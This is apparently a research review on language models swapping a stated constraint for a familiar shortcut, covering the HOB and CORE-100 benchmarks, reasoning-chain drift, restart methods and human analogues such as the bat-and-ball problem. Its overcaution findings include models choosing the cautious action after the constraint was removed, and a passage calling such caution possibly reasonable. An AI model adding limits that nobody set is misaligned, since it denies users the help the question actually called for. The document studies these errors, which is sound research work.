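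This method makes a model choose its answer without writing any reasoning first, so these scores also shouldn't be taken as the advice the models would give after thinking. The method can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away.

A low price, like a short distance, can pull an answer away from the user's goal. The researchers ran a similar test on six of the models with a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed. Five of the six rejected that shop at every price tested. Their scores still changed with the price, but the constraint that the shop must provide the service outweighed it.

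### A wider range of questions

The car wash problem belongs to a class of problems in which an attractive shortcut conflicts with an unstated constraint. To see how widely models fail on them, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts called the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. The shortcut might be the nearest place, the fastest method, the cheapest option or a shop whose name sounds right. In 142 basic scenarios, the constraint rules out the shortcut. The rest are variations, such as versions without the constraint or with a less tempting shortcut.

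The researchers gave each prompt to 14 models ten times, and another model graded the answers. The table shows average accuracy on the 142 basic scenarios.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window is missed | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
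| The method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition isn't met | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

The models answered 84.2% of all questions correctly, so they account for most hidden constraints. Car-wash questions were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 answered 60.6% of them correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1%.

Accuracy depended on how attractive the shortcut was, as it had in the distance experiment. The researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the shortcut for 19 scenarios. For instance, a car wash might be 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. The correct answer stayed the same across versions, but average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong shortcut, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

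HOB also includes versions without the constraint, on which accuracy averaged 73.9%. This suggests that some models chose the cautious option whether or not they needed to. But the two versions often differed in much more than the constraint. Of 100 pairs the researchers audited, only 4 were close enough in wording and length to meet their later standard for a minimal pair.

### Scoring pairs

For the third experiment, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with matched versions. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with a portable one, which reverses the better choice. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words.

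The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios. Five people judged each version of a scenario, and none of them saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. They fixed the final set before showing it to any of the tested models.

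The score for a model is its selectivity:

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint is active, and p(R) is how often it chooses that same action when the constraint has been removed. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% of the time with the constraint and 31% of the time without it:

S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it correctly answers every question that has an active constraint.

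Ten models answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two options. The last column of the table gives p(A) for the car-wash type alone.

| Model | p(A) | p(R) | S | p(A), car-wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
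| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the human raters, and the difference was small. The human score is probably too high, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios, and those on which people disagreed were unlikely to be included.

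Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem is true of only some models. Four of the ten models respected car-wash-type constraints at least 96% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so less than half the time. There were only 16 scenarios of this type. The original question had also been public for months when the researchers collected their data in July 2026, so some models may have learned the answer from discussions of it.

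### Adding a constraint that isn't there

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example. Going by its most frequent answer to each version of the 100 scenarios, it never missed a constraint, but in 19 scenarios it still chose the cautious action after the constraint was removed. It tended to answer as if there were still a catch, as it did on altered riddles, where it had the lowest score of nine models.

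Models do not always replace the question asked with an easier one. A model that recommends walking to the car wash has simplified the problem by dropping a requirement, but a model that treats a lamp as if it were too heavy to carry has made the problem harder by adding one. In both cases, the answer fits a situation the user did not describe.

Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but they aren't equally serious. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, while someone who drives there for a gift card only wastes a little petrol. If a model is unsure whether a constraint applies, assuming that it does may be reasonable. But when every question contains a hidden constraint, a high score could come from either caution or understanding.

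An AI grader can make the same error. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to scenarios without the constraint, but gave it notes describing the constraint from the original version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no errors in 480 gradings across all versions.

### Do prompts fix the problem?

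Stating the missing fact helps the models that overlook it. The researchers added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared it with an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. The relevant clause raised the share of correct choices by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by no more than 7 for any other model. So these models can often use the constraint once someone points it out, though a user who knows which fact the model will miss may not need to ask.

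General instructions had much less effect. The researchers tried three on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was asked to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

A fourth instruction backfired on DeepSeek R1. The instruction was to imagine that the most important resource or place in the prompt was unavailable, then check whether the answer would still work. The model became 31 percentage points more likely to apply a constraint that was absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy when the constraint was present barely changed, so this would not have shown up in a test without matched pairs.

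Asking models for a list of conditions had looked more promising on HOB. The share of prompts answered correctly all ten times rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4, to 74.8%, and by almost 7 points for Llama 4 Scout, to 57.8%. But Llama's overall gain came from versions of the scenarios without the hidden constraint. On basic scenarios with the constraint, where the instruction should have helped, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

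GPT-5.4's improvement is harder to attribute to extra caution, which would have raised one score and lowered the other. Its score rose both with the constraint, from 71.8% to 82.4%, and without it, from 58.9% to 70.9%. But on CORE-100 the same instruction reduced its selectivity by 0.04. Li and colleagues say that the two tests differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

The answer format may be part of the explanation. CORE-100 requires the answer on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason before replying has to choose before it can list any conditions. HOB accepts free-form answers, so a model can list the conditions first. The CORE-100 results are therefore weak evidence that written reasoning wouldn't help, and the researchers didn't test whether giving models more time to reason would improve their selectivity.

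## Does longer reasoning drift more, and why?

Longer chains of thought end in wrong answers more often than shorter ones, largely because harder problems take longer to work through. When researchers hold the problem fixed, extra reasoning usually preserves a correct answer or repairs a wrong one, although it can make answers worse when the prompt contains distracting material. Researchers don't yet know whether a concept is more likely to change in a longer chain, because most studies of drift track only the answer.

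### What the studies measure

A change in the answer is only a rough sign that the model has started answering a different question. An arithmetic slip can also make an answer worse, and checking for worsening answers misses any substitution present from the start. In the average-speed problem, for example, a chain that averages the two speeds from its first line is wrong throughout, so its answer never gets worse.

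Some studies compare the text of a chain with a known solution instead. *Think or Not?* (2025) introduced InfoBias, which estimates how little information a chain shares with a reference solution. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, InfoBias rose with the length of the chain and was higher for wrong answers. However, a correct solution by an unusual route might also have a high InfoBias. The contamination ratio used with ReasoningTrap comes closer to measuring substitution because it also compares the chain with the familiar problem's solution. This ratio tended to rise over the course of wrong chains.

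### Harder problems have longer chains

The InfoBias result compares chains on different problems, so it may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than the length of the chains. Suppose a model solves nine out of ten easy problems using about 1,000 tokens each, and three out of ten hard problems using about 10,000 each. Its long chains are right far less often than its short ones, possibly because the problems are harder. With only 1,000 tokens each, the model might solve none of the hard problems.

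Some designs deal with this better than others.

| Comparison | Same problem? | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short chains on different problems | No | The long chains may come from harder problems |
| Right and wrong chains of similar length | Not always | The wrong chains may come from harder problems |
| Several chains per problem, ranked by length | Yes | A chain may be long because it has gone wrong |
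| One problem with several reasoning budgets | Yes | Forced reasoning may differ from natural reasoning |
| Stopping or continuing at one point in a chain | Yes | The result may not apply at other points |

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ranked chains by length and also assigned reasoning budgets. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer is always 2.

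Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its chains grew, both when researchers assigned a reasoning budget and when the model chose its own length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest chains to 30% in its longest. Its accuracy didn't fall this way when the researchers assigned the budget, so its longest chains may have been long because the model was already confused. On logic puzzles, longer chains were also less accurate for most of the nine models tested, but larger assigned budgets either improved accuracy or had no clear effect.

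The fruit chains look more like concept substitution than most examples of "drift" do. The models started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and answered a different question from the one asked. On standard arithmetic tests, however, longer reasoning did no noticeable harm. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that distractors matter. It ranked five answers per question by length, and longer answers were better on two benchmarks and worse on two others. With distractors added, they were worse on all of them.

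### Commitment and verdict

The most careful measurements of what further reasoning does to an answer come from *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a paper from November 2026. It defines two probabilities at each step t of a chain:

commitment C(t) = the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now

verdict V(t) = the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues

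The model should stop reasoning when its current answer is more likely to be right than the answer it would reach by continuing. Suppose a chain has a 50% chance of ending correctly. Continuing lowers the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points if the current answer has a 75% chance of being right, and raises it by 25 points if the current answer has only a 25% chance.

Each change in the commitment has an expected part and a surprise:

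C(t+1) − C(t) = drift + surprise

Drift here means the expected change. It is negative when the next step is likely to make the current answer worse. The surprise is whatever else happens, and it averages zero. Adding up the drift over the rest of the chain gives the difference between the two probabilities:

V(t) − C(t) = total expected drift from step t to the end

An exact forecast of how a chain of thought will end does not drift up or down on average as the chain continues. If it were expected to fall later, it would already be lower now. The forecast therefore can't show by itself whether continuing helps or harms.

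To measure the commitment, the researchers paused each chain every 512 tokens, copied it, and told the copy to stop reasoning and answer. The original then continued. They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500, and found 379 chains with a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They generated four new continuations from the first pause at which each chain's copy answered correctly. They didn't select chains by how the originals ended, because choosing those that ended badly would have exaggerated the losses.

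Continuing to reason past a correct answer lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Most losses came from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

This experiment could only find a loss or no change, because every answer was correct to begin with. To count repairs as well, the researchers looked at all the chains still running at each length. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct chains finish, one right and one wrong chain remain, and accuracy falls to 50% although no answer has changed. The researchers separated this effect from real changes in the answers:

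change in accuracy = change in the answers of chains that continue + change in which chains are running

The table shows each part in percentage points, added up between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in accuracy | From changed answers | From other chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
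| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every row, answers improved in the chains that kept going. Accuracy fell for four of the models only because the easier problems had dropped out. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern when run to 16,384 tokens, but the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Stopping earlier would therefore gain little accuracy. Even using the correct answers to stop every chain at its best checkpoint would have added only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

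These results cover mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. The problems were also ordinary ones, for which the familiar reading is usually right. A model with a strong tendency to slip back into familiar problems would lose little accuracy on them, so the results don't rule out more drift on altered problems like the infertile rabbits.

### Finding the right answer and leaving it

In *Know When to Stop* (July 2026), Lee, Dai and colleagues use "answer drift" for chains that state the correct answer at some point but don't end with it. They analysed 960 chains that a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model wrote on AIME 2024, 32 for each problem. Longer chains were less accurate. Among chains of similar length, the wrong ones repeated calculations more often, except in the longest fifth. In the shortest fifth, wrong chains contained 14.6 repeated calculations per 100 words, compared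 with 4.9 in correct ones.

So something other than length separates correct chains from wrong ones. That could still be problem difficulty, because chains of equal length can come from problems that aren't equally hard. Hesitations such as "wait" were about as frequent in correct chains as in wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues then changed how the model learns. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, penalises every token equally in a chain with a wrong final answer, including tokens that led to a correct answer along the way. Their method, DASH, divides a chain wherever it states an answer, then rewards the stretches that lead to a correct answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one.

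The gains were small for this model. Across four mathematics tests, adding DASH raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5% with standard GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% with a variant called DR-GRPO. On AIME 2025, which the researchers describe as the test with the most answer drift, DASH raised accuracy from 45.4% to 47.2% with standard GRPO but lowered it from 50.3% to 47.5% with DR-GRPO.

The two printed examples show that answer drift can happen without concept substitution. In both, the original model keeps working on the same question and finds the correct answer several times, but it keeps rechecking that answer and runs out of tokens before giving a final one.

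Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested models on the same 60 AIME problems at several reasoning lengths, which kept difficulty fixed. They set each length in tokens, cutting off the reasoning at the limit and adding "Wait" when a model tried to finish early. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.2% with 500 tokens and 55.8% with 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% with 16,000.

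Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This threshold is unreliable because their figures are inconsistent. From 8,000 tokens onwards, they count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which would have to lower accuracy, but their reported accuracy rises from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000.

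They also read 80 of the chains that lost a correct answer. In 54, the model openly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and the remaining 10 showed degraded output. Most of these losses were therefore visible in the text, unlike a silent substitution.

### Thinking traps and adaptive restart

Studies of answer drift look for chains that reach the right answer and then lose it, so they miss chains that go wrong earlier. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, covers these cases by looking for the first wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts the rest of the chain. In one geometry problem, the model added a condition by assuming that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle, which wasn't given in the problem.

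The researchers collected 6,000 chains from four models on hard mathematics problems. Another model, which had the correct answers, marked the paragraph where each chain first went wrong. Two people checked 100 of these judgements, with 93% agreement. About 44% of the wrong turns came in the first fifth of the chain, so many long, wrong chains went wrong before they had grown long.

To test whether the wrong turn itself lowered the model's accuracy, the researchers cut chains at different points and let the model continue from there. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

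| Model | Cut before the wrong turn | Cut at a later attempt to check it | Cut at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong turn worked better than keeping it, even when the model had begun to question it. But more than 80% of the restarts still failed. Many of these problems were probably too hard for the models, or led them to repeat the mistake. Cutting before the wrong turn also discards more text than cutting after it, so part of the benefit may come from starting afresh.

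The researchers turned this finding into a method called Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart, or TAAR. A small model reads the chain and predicts where it went wrong and how likely it is to recover. What happens next depends on that likelihood:

- **60% or more:** the chain continues.
- **Between 10% and 60%:** the model restarts from just before the predicted wrong turn.
- **10% or less:** the model restarts from the same place with more randomness, or with an added instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

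On five mathematics and science tests, TAAR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 64.5% to 69.1%. Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points and GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.5, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 1.4. The researchers suggest that restarting sometimes threw away nearly correct reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model. The comparison is slightly unfair because TAAR used about 31% more tokens overall than the baseline.

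Choosing where to cut improved accuracy. With Qwen3-4B, always cutting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through gave average accuracies of 53% to 54% on four of the tests, while TAAR averaged 56.4%. With GPT-OSS-20B, TAAR beat the best fixed position by only 0.8 points.

### Recovery from disturbed chains

Models recover much more easily from errors that researchers insert than from errors they make themselves. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata took correct chains from nine open models and altered them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). They inserted false mathematical facts, wrong reasoning steps, random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia or the beginning of a chain on another topic. They also tried two harmless changes: a correct step from another model and a paraphrase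 of the chain so far.

Each model continued its own disturbed chain eight times, and counted as having recovered if at least five continuations reached the correct answer. In most cases the models recovered almost every time, across mathematics, science and logic problems. Early disturbances did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model was the least reliable. After five successive wrong steps, with reasoning in between, the two strongest models still answered more than 99% correctly.

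Expressions of doubt seem to help. Normally, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The rate rose sharply after a disturbance, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing removed much of this doubt from the chain, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the meaning.

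To test doubt more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each disturbance. On logic problems, this improved recovery by about 20 percentage points after an early switch to another topic, but by only about one point after a wrong reasoning step or false fact. Doubt therefore helps most when the reasoning has obviously gone off topic.

Recovering from a disruption also takes extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the chain's length on average, not counting the paragraph itself. This is direct evidence that disruptions can make a chain longer, so a correlation between length and errors doesn't establish that length causes errors.

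Two differences explain much of the contrast with thinking traps. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, whereas the trap experiments concentrated on problems where models had failed. The inserted errors were also easy to reject, such as a paragraph about the American Civil War in a chain about two-digit numbers. None of the disturbances replaced a condition with a closely related one, such as "permanently infertile" with "temporarily infertile", so the experiments didn't test how well models recover from that kind of error.

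### What could make a chain drift?

Longer reasoning could drift more simply because it has more steps at which a concept can change. If each step had a 0.1% chance of changing a concept, the chance of at least one change would be about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. But this calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, and it doesn't account for whether the model later corrects the change. An account of drift also has to explain why a particular concept changes and why the change persists.

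Researchers have proposed four causes of drift. They have tested the first, the influence of a model's own text, by editing its chain of thought, and the second, the pull of familiar patterns, by editing prompts. The evidence for the third, falling attention to the stated conditions, is only correlational. The fourth is rewards that depend on the answer, and the one relevant training experiment didn't measure concept substitution.

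### The model's own earlier text

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own output. Once a chain contains the phrase "temporarily infertile", the model can later treat the phrase as if it were part of the problem. The restart experiments support this explanation, since removing the mistaken step made success more likely.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tested the same idea by adding text. At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, the researchers inserted a sentence in the model's own voice saying it had made an error and giving a specific wrong number as the answer. When they made the model answer immediately, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the inserted number 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without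 the insertion (94.4%).

Earlier text therefore strongly affects what the model writes next, but longer reasoning can undo the effect when the problem is within the model's ability, as it did here. However, the inserted sentence gave only a wrong answer, which the model could still check against its correct working. A changed condition near the start could affect all the working that follows.

Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's disturbed chains. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65.3% of cases when continuing its own chains and in 67.1% when continuing those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B recovered in 97.1% of cases when continuing the small model's chains. On these problems, the ability of the continuing model mattered far more than the quality of the chain it continued.

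### The pull of common patterns

Models may also return to a familiar problem because similar text is common in their training data. Experiments that change the prompt are good evidence for part of this claim. Models did better on the easy chameleon puzzle when it was reworded to be about football fans, and in the car-wash study a short distance made them more likely to give the usual advice to walk.

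Gema and colleagues found a related effect when they phrased trivial counting questions as famous paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 model became more accurate as they added more distractors. They suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model stopped treating the question as difficult and simply counted.

These experiments show that a familiar form can cause errors, but not that the effect comes from the training data. Testing that would require training similar models with and without the familiar problems. The correlation between reciting a riddle and failing its altered version is consistent with the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it. The effect also may not grow with the length of the reasoning, since a model can mistake the problem for a familiar one in its first sentence.

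### Less attention to the stated conditions

A model may drift because it uses the original conditions less after it has written a lot of other text. Li, Yu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) studied this in *When Thinking Fails*, using instructions such as "use no commas" or "write at least 400 words". Step-by-step reasoning made most models follow such instructions less well. On 541 prompts, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed (90.6% to 90.2%).

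Models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Every earlier token receives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues marked the tokens that state a constraint and calculated their average weight, which they call constraint attention:

constraint attention = (total weight on constraint tokens) / (number of constraint tokens)

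They averaged this over the parts of the model that compute attention and over the tokens of the final answer. Then they compared answers with and without reasoning:

attention drop = constraint attention without reasoning − constraint attention with reasoning

The drop was positive in most cases. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made the answer worse than when reasoning had improved it.

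We should expect some drop in attention to the constraint even if the model is working well. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, so each has a weight of 0.01. If it then writes 900 tokens of reasoning, each token's weight falls to 0.001, including those that state the constraint. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) uses a score that adjusts for the constraint's share of the text. But the paper compares successful answers with failed ones, so it can't establish that low attention caused the failures.

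Comparing good and bad outcomes is more informative than the drop itself, because both groups include reasoning. But Li and colleagues didn't change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed. The length of the reasoning also had almost no relationship with whether it helped or harmed. On the 541 prompts, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across 13 models, where 0 means no linear relationship. If attention to the conditions faded steadily as the chain grew and this caused the failures, longer reasoning should have done more harm.

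### Rewards for reaching an answer

Training that rewards only the final answer could encourage substitution. On a standard problem, a model that skims the conditions and applies the usual solution gets the same reward as one that reads every word, and gets it faster if the usual solution is shorter. Skimming would reduce the reward only on altered problems, which may be rare in training.

DASH is an experiment on rewards. Chains abandoned their approach 41% less often when DASH was added to DR-GRPO, and response length barely changed. But DASH still scores each stretch of reasoning by the answer it leads to, so a substitution that happens to produce the correct answer earns the same reward as any other success.

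The comparisons of Qwen3 with long reasoning on and off don't test this explanation either, because both settings use the same trained model. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, penalise only one for ignoring a stated condition, and compare the two on altered problems they hadn't seen.

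## How does it compare with associative error in people?

People make similar errors. They answer easier questions than the ones asked, overlook a wrong word that is close to the right one, and stick with a practised method when a better one is available. A close resemblance to something familiar often triggers these errors, as it does in language models. But similar mistakes can come from different processes, and there is little evidence that people and models make them for the same reason.

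### Attribute substitution

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people who face a difficult question often answer an easier one instead, usually without realising it. They called this attribute substitution. For it to happen, the quality being judged must be hard to assess, a related quality must come readily to mind, and the person must fail to catch the swap.

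Kahneman considered a 1973 experiment he ran with Amos Tversky to be the most direct evidence of substitution. It used a character sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student. One group rated how similar Tom was to a typical student in each of nine fields. A second group judged how likely he was to be studying each field, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity ratings. They should also have reflected the size of each field, but their correlation with the third group's estimates was −0.65. Participants had answered a question about probability as if it were about resemblance.

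The experiment doesn't establish that participants relied on similarity unknowingly. A participant could have decided that the character sketch was more informative than enrolment figures and relied on similarity deliberately.

People can also replace a hard question with an easier one they have just been thinking about. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the same happiness question came after the dating question.

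### The bat-and-ball problem

The best-known example of attribute substitution is a short piece of arithmetic. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. If the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, what is the price of the ball? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents:

ball + (ball + 1.00) = 1.10

2 × ball = 0.10

ball = 0.05

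According to the substitution account, people replace "costs $1.00 more than the ball" with "costs $1.00" and correctly solve the resulting problem. Models make an error of the same form on altered puzzles when they replace the stated condition with a simpler one.

In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested whether people notice when they substitute an easier question for the one they were asked. They gave 248 students the bat-and-ball problem and a control problem with nothing to substitute. In the control problem, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, and the magazine costs $2. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

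Almost all the students (98%) solved the control problem, but only 21% solved the bat-and-ball problem, and 99.5% of the wrong answers were 10 cents. Students who answered 10 cents were less confident in that answer than in their control answer. So they seem to have sensed that something was wrong, though not strongly enough to change their answer.

In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 264 students. Confidence fell again among those who made the substitution and barely changed among those who answered correctly. This time 50% solved the problem, possibly because some had seen similar questions before.

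Another possible explanation for the lower confidence is that "$1 more than" is harder to read than "$2". Confidence stayed steady among the students who answered correctly, which counts against this, although they may have checked their answers and reassured themselves.

### Is the 10-cent answer really a substitution?

Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 new studies with 72,310 participants, mostly about the bat-and-ball problem. According to the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd's commentary, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, one of the experiments suggests that most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. People are also often aware of how they got their answer, which doesn't fit the idea of an automatic, unconscious process.

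Other researchers have raised similar objections. *The bat-and-ball problem* (2019) argues that the error process is conscious. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which presents a model for telling intuition from calculation, treats 10 cents as the result of the wrong calculation. It argues that intuitive estimates usually vary from person to person, whereas nearly everyone who gets this problem wrong gives the same number. This argument isn't decisive, because the substituted problem, in which the bat costs $1.00, also has only one answer.

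The two accounts are partly compatible. A person can know they are subtracting without realising that the subtraction answers a different question. Similarly, a chain of thought can explicitly average two speeds with no indication that the question asks for a different quantity, the average speed.

Meyer and Frederick also found that people often keep the wrong answer after reflecting. Nearly half of online participants answered 10 cents even after researchers told them it was incorrect. A forum post, *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, reproduces the most extreme version, which used larger prices, stated that the answer was $5 and asked people to enter the number 5. Still, 23% failed to give the correct answer. Some of them probably hadn't read the question, so this figure reflects inattention as much as intuition.

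### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", including people who know that Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson described this error in 1981, and psychologists call it the Moses illusion.

Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates Erickson and Mattson's results and those of later studies. In their first experiment, participants saw each question on a screen for five seconds and missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time. There were only four trick questions, so the exact figure means little. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for participants to judge true or false, the rate was 26.5%.

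Participants missed 33.2% of the wrong names that were similar in meaning to the correct name and 13.5% of those that were similar in sound. But they missed one of the four similar-sounding names 53% of the time and the other three 0% or 1% of the time, so the average for sound comes almost entirely from that one name.

Later experiments changed the conditions and measured how often people still missed the wrong word.

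| Change | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Using a less closely related wrong name | 29% | 16% |
| Moving the emphasis of the sentence onto the wrong word | 34.1% | 9.2% |
| Asking for accuracy instead of a balance of speed and accuracy | 32.9% | 18.3% |
| Printing the wrong word in capitals | 36% | 23% |
| First asking about a difference between the right and wrong names | 42% | 30% |

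All five changes helped, but none removed the illusion. A large enough difference in meaning can remove it. *The Moses illusion* points out that the effect doesn't occur when "Nixon" replaces "Moses". It favours a two-stage explanation, in which people first check roughly whether a question matches what they know and look closely only if it doesn't. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so the question passes the rough check.

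Context can also keep people from noticing a wrong word. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, 26% to 46% noticed that survivors don't need burying, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People presumably expect a question about burial after a plane crash. In another version, only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead".

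Adding background details relevant to the choice of burial place cut the share who noticed from 76% to 49%. This resembles the car-wash question, where the short distance is relevant to the usual choice between walking and driving but isn't the real constraint.

### Fixation on a practised method

Luchins (1942) asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. For example, with jars A, B and C holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they had to obtain 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

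B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

After several problems with this solution, Luchins gave people one with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised method still works (39 − 15 − 6 = 18), but adding A and C is much simpler (15 + 3 = 18). People who had practised the long method tended to keep using it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half found the short solution when Luchins told them "Don't be blind".

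Crooks and McNeil, psychologists at the University of Notre Dame, had participants solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 problems with the long method before giving them one with a shortcut. Participants' flexibility fell linearly as practice increased, although Luchins had informally reported that extra practice made no difference.

Studies disagree on whether people do better with real jars, where they can see the water. Luchins and Luchins found little benefit in 1950, but Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn later reported in *Einstellung defused* that handling real jars reduced the Einstellung effect.

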